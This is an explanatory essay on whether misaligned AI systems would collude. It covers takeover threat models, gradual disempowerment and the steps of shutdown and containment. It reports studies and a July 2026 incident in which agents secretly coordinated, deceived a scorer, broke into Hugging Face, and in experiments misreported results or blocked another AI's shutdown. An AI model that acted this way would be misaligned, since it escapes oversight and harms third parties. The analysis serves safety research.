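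AIs that could prove things about each other could undermine debate, a proposed safety method in which AIs point out the flaws in each other's reasoning for a human judge. Two such debaters might agree not to mention the important flaws. But unlike short programs, today's models get most of their behaviour from their weights, and nobody knows how to prove from a large model's weights what it will do. The theorem shows that agents with opposed goals could trust each other in principle, but not whether real AI systems will be able to.

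*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* calls arguments of this kind plausible but says an alliance wouldn't depend on them. It also gives a related argument that reasoners should think more alike as they improve, because poor reasoners each make different mistakes. A superintelligence might then predict another's decision partly by considering what it would decide itself.

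*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how AIs from rival countries could form an alliance. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They help negotiate a treaty under which the two countries replace them with a jointly designed AI. The new AI is supposed to keep the peace, but it serves a compromise between the goals of the two old ones and later kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that AIs would do this. But it illustrates a weakness in relying on national rivalry to keep AIs from cooperating, since rival governments also negotiate and may want their AIs to help.

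### Why they might not

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that people can prevent AIs from colluding. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he says that deceptive cooperation becomes harder the more the systems differ in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. A developer could ask several unrelated systems for solutions and several others for criticism, without letting any of them remember earlier sessions.

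Drexler later told Yudkowsky that safety researchers had dismissed promising methods because they expected AIs to collude. He thought dismissing them required something like a theorem rather than general claims about smart entities. He also objected to treating every superintelligent system as a mind with plans for the world, because a system might perform a particular task at a superintelligent level and have no goals beyond it.

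Yudkowsky replied that he had no formal proof and that some possible groups of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that developers could find one with present training methods. He found it more plausible that weaker AIs might not cooperate, but asked how people could use them to protect the world from stronger AIs six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them to design and build strong defences in advance, while defenders could still move first and had most of the resources. So even if weaker AIs never colluded, people would need enough time to build those defences.

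AIs with different goals may have no more reason to side with each other than with people. If two AIs and humanity all have real power, any two could combine against the third. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare people in this position to small states, which often gain influence by joining alliances. People might offer a misaligned AI a modest but secure reward for exposing a plot. They could often check its information even though they couldn't be sure of its motives. If it reported that another AI had stolen a password, for instance, investigators could look for evidence that someone had used the password.

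A plot with many members is also hard to keep secret. If each of 20 AIs has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

With 100 AIs, it falls to about 0.6 percent. This is encouraging if the AIs decide independently, but 100 copies of one model may all make the same choice.

Whatever allows AIs to trust each other may also help people check them. If one AI could inspect another's weights and confirm that it would keep its promises, developers might use the same method to find out whether it was aligned. Developers would also have better access, since a company can examine its own model's weights and a rival company's AI normally can't. If the AIs had to rely on messages instead, people could read the messages or pretend to be another AI. The AI workers in Karnofsky's scenario might email each other about their plans,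 but they couldn't easily tell who was answering.

This argument fails if checking an AI requires abilities that only another superintelligence has, which Yudkowsky expects. People might still have the advantage for a time, while AI systems are capable enough to help inspect one another but not to make reliable secret deals.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic about conflicts between goals, claiming that agents which seek power for different ends usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. These outcomes need not be catastrophic, but two AIs could also benefit each other at people's expense. People might also be in danger if the AIs couldn't reach any arrangement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that long wars between AIs could make humanity a civilian casualty, and they prefer a multipolar world partly because they hope such wars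 would be rare.

### How much variety helps

In the earlier example of ten AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, independence made it much likelier that at least one would be. But one may not be enough, and the value of variety depends on how many aligned systems people need:

| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Chance if independent | Chance if all ten are alike |
|---|---|---|
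| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 10% |

Variety among ten AI systems helps a great deal if people need only one honest AI to warn them. But if they need six to win a fight, and each system has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned, variety makes success almost impossible because six unlikely successes would have to happen together. Ten identical systems would have a 10 percent chance of all being aligned. Variety helps even when people need six systems if alignment usually works. With an 80 percent chance for each system, independence raises the chance of having at least six aligned systems from 80 percent to about 97 percent.

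Current models' mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time on a question with four options. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

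*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to favour models similar to itself. An AI checking a similar system could therefore miss its faults even if the two were not colluding. However, both papers measured errors in answering questions, and models that make the same mistakes do not necessarily have the same goals.

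### Experiments on collusion

Researchers have also tested whether models will help each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo, Vazquez and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a simulated market. Sellers that could message each other were more inclined to coordinate their prices. How much they coordinated varied between models and also depended on whether the model was under oversight or pressure from an authority. Price-fixing pays each seller directly, so this experiment gives little indication of what models would do for each other if helping left them worse off.

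*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues, comes closer to that question. The researchers gave models ordinary tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI's shutdown. Some models misreported results or interfered with the shutdown to keep the other AI running, though nobody had asked them to protect it. They did so more often if the other AI had cooperated with them before. The situations were staged, and the models may have been playing a role that the scenario seemed to suggest. But a model that did the same while monitoring a real system would still be an unreliable monitor.

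### Cooperation in the July 2026 incident

The July 2026 incident involved far more agents than these experiments, and nobody had set it up to study cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a place to leave messages for one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

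The main message board began with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents with the same task formed teams, and others exchanged advice on different tasks.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are like this. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

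The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check their methods, so they could have submitted the answers they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

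The work became surprisingly organised. One agent, which had an unusually large budget for its task, inherited notes from the board's founder and began to coordinate the others. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. During the attack, other agents took over coordination and assigned their peers different parts of the job. The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and when others should wait.

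Nobody had designed this organisation. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training.

### Agents that took risks for the group

Some agents ran experiments that might help the others but could ruin their own tasks. The coordinators looked for volunteers with little of their budgets left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone ahead.

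Agents in that position were giving up very little, since they expected to fail anyway. They resemble the AI in the earlier calculation that needed only a small chance of success because it would lose little by failing. But one agent agreed to end its run early with most of a very large budget left, after others urged it to make the sacrifice.

One agent was less generous. It was the first to propose a certain kind of risky experiment and prepared to try it, but backed out after estimating the danger to its own task. By then, several other agents had already taken the risk at its suggestion.

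Wijk and colleagues also used AI to classify the reasons for joining the attack in 100 agents' written reasoning. Ninety-seven agents mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could give more than one reason, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Going by these figures, the agents cooperated more because they faced the same obstacle than out of loyalty.

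### Conflicts and refusals

The agents often got in each other's way. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. OpenAI describes an agent complaining that a peer had ignored several requests to pause.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

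This suggests that AIs don't need the elaborate proofs Yudkowsky imagines in order to work together. The agents managed with ordinary security tools and a lot of unearned trust. But a signature only shows who sent a message, not whether the sender is telling the truth. These agents had little reason to lie to each other, while two AIs dividing up the world would have much to gain by lying.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that the others' access to Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The third agent had itself found the passwords used in the attack, so it objected to one tactic and not to the break-in.

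Few agents refused to take part. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. Agents could also persuade others that hesitated. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Within six minutes, another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated this as authorisation.

No agent alerted a human, though Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

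If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1 percent chance of telling someone, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so was about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance of telling someone was much lower than 1 percent, or the agents weren't making independent decisions. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. There is much less reason to expect a large conspiracy to leak when most of its members are copies of the same model.

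For the same reason, the incident doesn't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Drexler. It is strong evidence that copies of a model will cooperate without permission when they face the same obstacle, but much weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would do so or that AIs with conflicting goals would keep a bargain.

### Late detection and how the attack ended

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the cooperation. Agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

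The agents' heavy activity then caused an outage on 4 July. The repairs happened to erase the board, but the people in charge of the response didn't realise how important it was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

Most of the attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when another alert finally led the company to investigate.

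AI checks might have caught them much sooner. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its automated reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when shown records of the incident. Neither system was running on these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

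These results support the idea that AI systems can check one another, even when they come from the same company. But OpenAI got these results after it knew what to look for. The agents were also easier to catch because they wrote openly about what they were doing. They often reasoned about getting past automated security, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of trying to hide from people. A group that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to detect.

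### Cotra's interpretation and a sceptical one

Cotra, one of the three investigators, was alarmed by how quickly things had changed. Six months earlier, the typical public example of an AI cheating on a test was a single agent altering a file. She estimated that the July incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover.

Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models as the company built them, and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation. If the company handed more of its work to those models, the group might gain control of its AI development. Governments and armies might depend on the company's AI by then. She adds that the July agents weren't trying hard to be secretive, and that a later group might not give such a clear warning.

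Her "halfway" is only an impression, and the second half could be much harder. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and most of what they did would have been pointless afterward. A hidden operation would need a goal that lasted for months. However, agents near the end of their runs used the board to pass their notes to others, which shows how a project can continue after its original members stop running.

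In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), the computer scientist Newport says he thinks such interpretations read too much into the agents' words. An agent, he says, is a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. The model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. It may also imitate science fiction, because the model was trained on many stories about AIs that rebel. Newport blames the companies for running such programs without supervision, and argues that other kinds of AI are much easier to control.

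Newport first described the swarm as a routine technique in which one agent passes parts of its task to helpers. Commenters pointed out that these agents had been running separately and had found each other. He corrected his description on 1 September, adding that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, so the communication may have been less surprising than it seemed.

His doubts about written reasoning weaken claims that the agents were excited, altruistic or troubled by their consciences, but not the evidence that they exchanged thousands of messages, carried out each other's assignments and broke into another company. For someone trying to stop them, it would matter little whether they cooperated out of loyalty or out of a habit learned in training.

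### Limits of the investigation

The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days. The period they studied ended on 13 July, so they didn't examine the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. They also couldn't question the model that had done most of the damage. Their records covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

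OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

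The biggest difficulty was that three investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better or more impressive than they were.

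Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on its own copies' misconduct. They considered that it might cover for the copies. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

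## How humans could lose to AI systems that do not coordinate

Closing the message board would have hindered the agents in the July 2026 incident, but it would do nothing against AI systems that seek power separately. Carlsmith imagines an Agent A that escapes from an AI lab and starts copying itself onto server farms in one country. Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that Agent A escaped. If this happens often enough, and people can't find and contain the escaped agents, humans could lose power to AIs that never worked together and may even be fighting each other.

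This is a correlation DSA. Carlsmith calls it short-term if the attempts must fall within a relatively short period for humans to lose power, and long-term if they can be spread over a relatively long one.

Carlsmith gives no exact length for either period. The test is whether people can deal with one attempt before the next begins. If Agents A and B escape six months apart, people may have regained full control by the time Agent B starts. If they escape a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

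A long-term correlation DSA is more worrying where it exists, because even attempts that are not closely timed could together cause a catastrophe. But it is easier to avoid, because people have longer to correct each attempt.

### Why separate AIs might act at about the same time

Many AIs are unlikely to attempt a takeover at the same moment by chance, but one event could give them all a reason to try. In the earlier invented example, an AI needed a 79 percent chance of success before a takeover was worth attempting. Suppose fifty AIs have that threshold and each puts its chances at 60 percent. If a war or natural disaster raises those estimates to 80 percent, all fifty have reason to try, even if they have never communicated with each other.

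One AI's visible rebellion could also prompt others to rebel. It might cause enough disorder to give them an opening. If people caught the first AI, they might start inspecting the rest, which would make waiting riskier. Others might join because they expected the rebellion to succeed and wanted a share of the gains. Carlsmith notes that this begins to look like coordination, but the AIs don't need to have communicated beforehand.

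Small differences between AIs could then matter a great deal. Suppose one AI out of ten will act unprompted, another will act once it sees one attempt, another once it sees two, and so on up to the last, which waits for nine. The first attempt leads the other nine to follow, one after another. But if the AI that was waiting for one attempt waits for two instead, the first AI acts alone. Developers who tested the AIs individually would find this group almost identical to the original.

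Similar models could also fail at the same time because they share flaws. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that one unusual input can trigger the same mistake in every agent, and that an operator may take their agreement as a sign that the checks worked.

Blocking communication can prevent a coordination DSA but not these common causes. Developers might hide news of other AIs' attempts from a model, but they could hardly hide a war from an AI that manages shipping, because it needs to know which ports are open. Using more varied models would help against shared flaws. It would help less against a war that really did make takeover easier, because very different AIs could all notice the opportunity.

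### How the speed of correction matters

The average number of uncorrected cases equals the rate at which cases arise multiplied by the time each takes to correct. If two AIs a month start seeking power and people need three months to correct each one, the average is

2 × 3 = 6

If correction takes a week, or about 0.23 months, the average is

2 × 0.23 ≈ 0.5

Suppose people would lose control if ten cases were ever active at once. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much quick correction could help:

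| Time to correct each case | Average number active | Chance that ten or more are active at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 8% |
| One month | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| One week | About 0.5 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The last column assumes that cases arise independently and that someone is always free to deal with a new one. Both assumptions fail when one event triggers many cases at once. A single response team that needs a week for each case can easily handle two a month, because it has time for more than four. But if a war prompts twelve AIs to act in the same week, the team will need twelve weeks to deal with them all.

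All twelve are active at once, which is already more than people can withstand. Even if people could withstand them, the team would need twelve weeks to correct them all, and the average wait for a correction would rise from one week to six and a half. The AIs at the back of the queue would have nearly three months to copy themselves. Yet the team's capacity might look adequate over the year, since it could handle 52 cases and only 36 occurred.

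### Critch's account of production with nobody in charge

In all of these cases, some AI seeks power. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that humanity could die out without any person or AI system being the main cause. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there.

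Critch's main story, the Production Web, starts with software that helps managers make decisions:

1. The software works so well that companies let it replace their managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need no human workers.
3. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't.
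4. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on them for basic needs.
5. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. The result is the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Shutting down one company would leave its customers to a competitor. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give AI systems better goals. He suspects that changing the rules for everyone may sometimes be easier than stopping one participant.

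### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that better cooperation would help, but argued in the comments that Critch's stories still depend on alignment failing. He said a company that served its shareholders could compete just as hard and then spend its profits as they wished, whereas the shareholders in the Production Web get nothing and eventually die. He considered it a typical example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owner satisfied day to day while drifting away from what she really wants.

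Critch replied that the drift could come from choices the owners make. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it understands what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting, even though the AI warns that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping these meetings, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That is a good reason to worry if small errors build up, but not if the AI helps people find and fix them.

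They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95 percent of her income in a world where the average is 99 percent. By his estimate, her share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy. Critch expected ruthless companies to gain in another way, because societies that cared about people would copy them or invest in them to keep up.

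Christiano has the better argument about how the scenario ends. If an AI honestly told its owners that the company's next expansion would kill them, they and their governments would have every reason to stop the expansion. But competition could still lead companies to use AI before it was that trustworthy. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether researchers should work on aligning individual systems or helping their owners cooperate.

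In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans went extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most. By 2024, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50 percent.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this argument from companies to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. That dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and AI could end it through many small improvements, without any sudden jump in capability or any AI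 seeking power.

People mostly get money by doing useful work, and what they buy determines much of what companies produce. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI replaces human workers, most people lose their main source of income and can no longer put pressure on employers by striking. Companies that insist on human oversight may also lose out to faster competitors.

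Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but influence a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, where they became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting.

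States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can refuse to carry out an order, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could do the same, and automated police might break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to write and explain the laws.

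One of these systems may not be able to rescue the others. If wages disappeared, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people keep moving the problem around, trusting the state to fix the economy, culture to restrain the state, and perhaps the economy to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems would depend less on people at the same time.

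### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that people would still own the AI. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the income from AI labour would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that their AIs could invest it for them. Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Davidson adds that even if AIs earned wages, people could tax them heavily. Because few people own much capital, he expects a small group of humans to gain power rather than all humans to lose it.

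Owning property at the start of a technological revolution doesn't guarantee power at the end of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit also points out that Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has little say in how the government spends them. A critic replied that English kings lost their powers largely through war and revolution, which makes the monarchy a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a quiet loss of control.

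Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if alignment worked. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

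Kulveit doubts that those advisers would work for the people nominally in charge. Companies and governments will build the most capable AIs, and may align them with the institution's interests rather than its leader's. An AI aligned with a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and authority even against the wishes of the minister or the public. This is a plausible way for a leader to lose influence, but Davidson can still ask why the leader wouldn't notice and change the AI's instructions.

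Even an AI completely loyal to one person might not solve problems that require many people to agree. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. Or they might compete to be the first to commit to threats they couldn't withdraw, and the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated deal for fear of a trap. The co-author is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

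Critics also say the public seems strangely passive in this scenario. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down. People who were losing their jobs or their say in politics would probably organise, and the trend might stop or reverse. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building for machines.

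Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. The example also supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. Unlike in the AI scenario, though, tobacco companies still needed human customers and governments still needed human taxpayers.

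Davidson suggests that people can wait and respond to these problems as they appear. Waiting would bring better evidence and more capable AI to help. But workers can strike only while employers need them, so people may lose some ways of responding before the danger is obvious.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of fast AI researchers would be trying to fix it. If they sabotaged that work instead, the danger would again be misaligned power-seeking. He still describes a version of gradual disempowerment that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and users prefer AIs that flatter them and play down warnings. People come to believe that it is fine for AIs to pursue pointless goals of their own, partly because that belief justifies what they are already doing.

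### Whether this is still a contest

In gradual disempowerment, companies and countries at first use AI to compete with each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI is trying to beat another company, not humanity. Disempowerment can happen without any AI opposing people or even wanting anything. The process becomes a distributed contest between humans and AI systems only if the AIs start using their position to pursue their own goals.

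The concept of a DSA also fits this scenario poorly. Carlsmith admits that he is already stretching it when he applies it to AIs that don't coordinate, since they may have no common strategy. If people lose control through competition alone, there may be no agent or group that could dominate the world, so it would be a mistake to look for one that holds a DSA. The concept is still useful for judging how dangerous power-seeking would be in such a world. AIs that ran the economy, the police and the army could have a correlation DSA for years without using it.

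*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a more suitable approach by starting with what people want to keep control of rather than what AI might do. It describes three kinds of disempowerment identified by Bales (2024): domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. People who were rich, healthy and free from threats could still be disenfranchised. Under this approach, people also might not need to control AI directly to keep control of what they care about, which is compatible with Davidson's view that handing many decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

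There is no obvious system to correct here, because each one may be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major company decisions, and how difficult laws are for people to understand. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. But they expect such limits to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that enforced them could fall behind. They write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

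## Whether shutdown and containment can still succeed

Gradual disempowerment may leave people with nothing in particular to switch off. If a particular AI system is seeking power they at least have a target, but switching it off is only one part of stopping it. A complete response takes seven steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Identify the system responsible.
3. Decide to stop it.
4. Find every copy.
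5. Cut off its computing power and its access to other systems.
6. Confirm that it is gone.
7. Prevent a repeat.

The response fails if any step fails. If people had a 90 percent chance at each step, independently of the others, they would complete all seven less than half the time:

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Containment can begin sooner, before responders have found every copy.

### The seven steps in each picture

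A system far ahead of all others may show no warning signs, because it has good reason to behave well until it can win. When many systems compete, some weaker ones will misbehave early and badly, but people can still take a long time to find out. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki and turned it into a message board. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, this came to light only on 4 September, when independent researchers published their evidence.

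The next step is to work out whose system it is. If only one AI in the world could have carried out an attack, investigators have one suspect, but with many developers they may have dozens. Five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken in. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025), players acted as the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND did not tell them until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were AI agents spreading out of control, with no known motives. The exercise highlighted how much an international response depends on knowing who is responsible.

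Somebody then has to decide to act. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in June 2026 but let the tests continue, which Senator Josh Hawley later called "reckless". If one system is far ahead, a single company or government can make this decision, but it may also be the one that trusts the system most and has the most to lose by stopping it. If several systems compete, a hospital or bank can switch to another supplier's model while engineers examine the first one, which makes shutdown less disruptive. Switching doesn't help if the other models have the same fault.

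Finding every copy of an AI system gets much harder as copies multiply. If investigators have a 99.9 percent chance of finding any given copy, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding all of 100 copies, but only about one chance in 22,000 of finding all of 10,000. They could therefore remove nearly every copy and still be unable to confirm that the system was gone.

| Step | One system far ahead | Many comparable systems |
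|---|---|---|
| Notice | It may behave well until it can win | Weaker systems misbehave early, but nobody can watch them all |
| Identify the system | Few suspects | Many suspects, including models that users have modified |
| Decide | One company or government can act, but may trust the system | Users can switch models, but many governments may have to agree |
| Find every copy | Feasible while it runs in a few known data centres | Copies run in many countries from the start |
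| Cut off computing power and access | Easy early on, impossible once it has a DSA | Feasible for one system, very costly for many at once |
| Confirm it is gone | Inspectors are less capable than the system | Other AIs can help, but may share the fault |
| Prevent a repeat | One developer has to fix the problem | Every developer has to fix it |

### The first critical try

People could shut down an AI with a unilateral decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if it let them, because by definition it could defeat any attempt to stop it. Yudkowsky argues that humanity therefore has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that would kill everybody if its goals were wrong. People couldn't learn from a failure on that try, as they can from failures with weaker systems, because no one would survive it.

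Carlsmith uses "first critical try" to mean the first time an AI has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). From then on, avoiding catastrophe depends on what the AI chooses to do, because nothing else can stop it. He takes this seriously but doesn't think it makes the problem hopeless. Nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone, but he argues that this is alarming only if the disaster is likely. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be deadly, but the risk is too small to worry about.

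People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt. Engineers landed astronauts on the Moon by practising in safer conditions until they knew enough to try the landing. Carlsmith adds that success may not always take special skill. For example, a developer might be unsure whether its AI is only pretending to share its goals, when the training never produced that kind of deception. Running the AI would then be a frightening gamble, but it would turn out well.

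The main question is whether safer tests resemble the real situation closely enough. Unlike a rocket engine, an AI may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If so, even a thousand successful tests may be little evidence of what the AI would do with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

It may also be hard to tell when the critical try has arrived. Carlsmith notes that there may be no exact point at which an AI gains a DSA, only a series of models with better and better chances. Suppose four successive models would have a 1, 10, 40 and 85 percent chance of taking over if they tried, and that each, like the AI in the earlier invented example, needs a 79 percent chance for an attempt to be worthwhile. The first three behave well and the fourth tries to take over, although all four have the same goals. To foresee this, developers would need to have measured how much power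 each model could take, as well as how it behaved.

A misaligned AI may not wait that long. In the same example, an AI that expected developers to replace its goals soon would act with only an 11 percent chance of success. The third model would then make an attempt that would probably fail and give people their warning, but with a 40 percent risk that they would lose everything.

If people prevented any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) on its own, as Carlsmith hopes, they would avoid the critical try that a unilateral DSA creates. A coordination DSA, in which a group of AIs could take over by working together, would also create a critical try, but a takeover would depend on all the members choosing to take part.

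### What warning shots can teach

Before any critical try, much of the evidence would come from warning shots. Carlsmith expects these to come from weaker systems because such systems are worse at judging what they can get away with and easier to stop. Developers can also try to provoke misbehaviour in settings they are confident they control.

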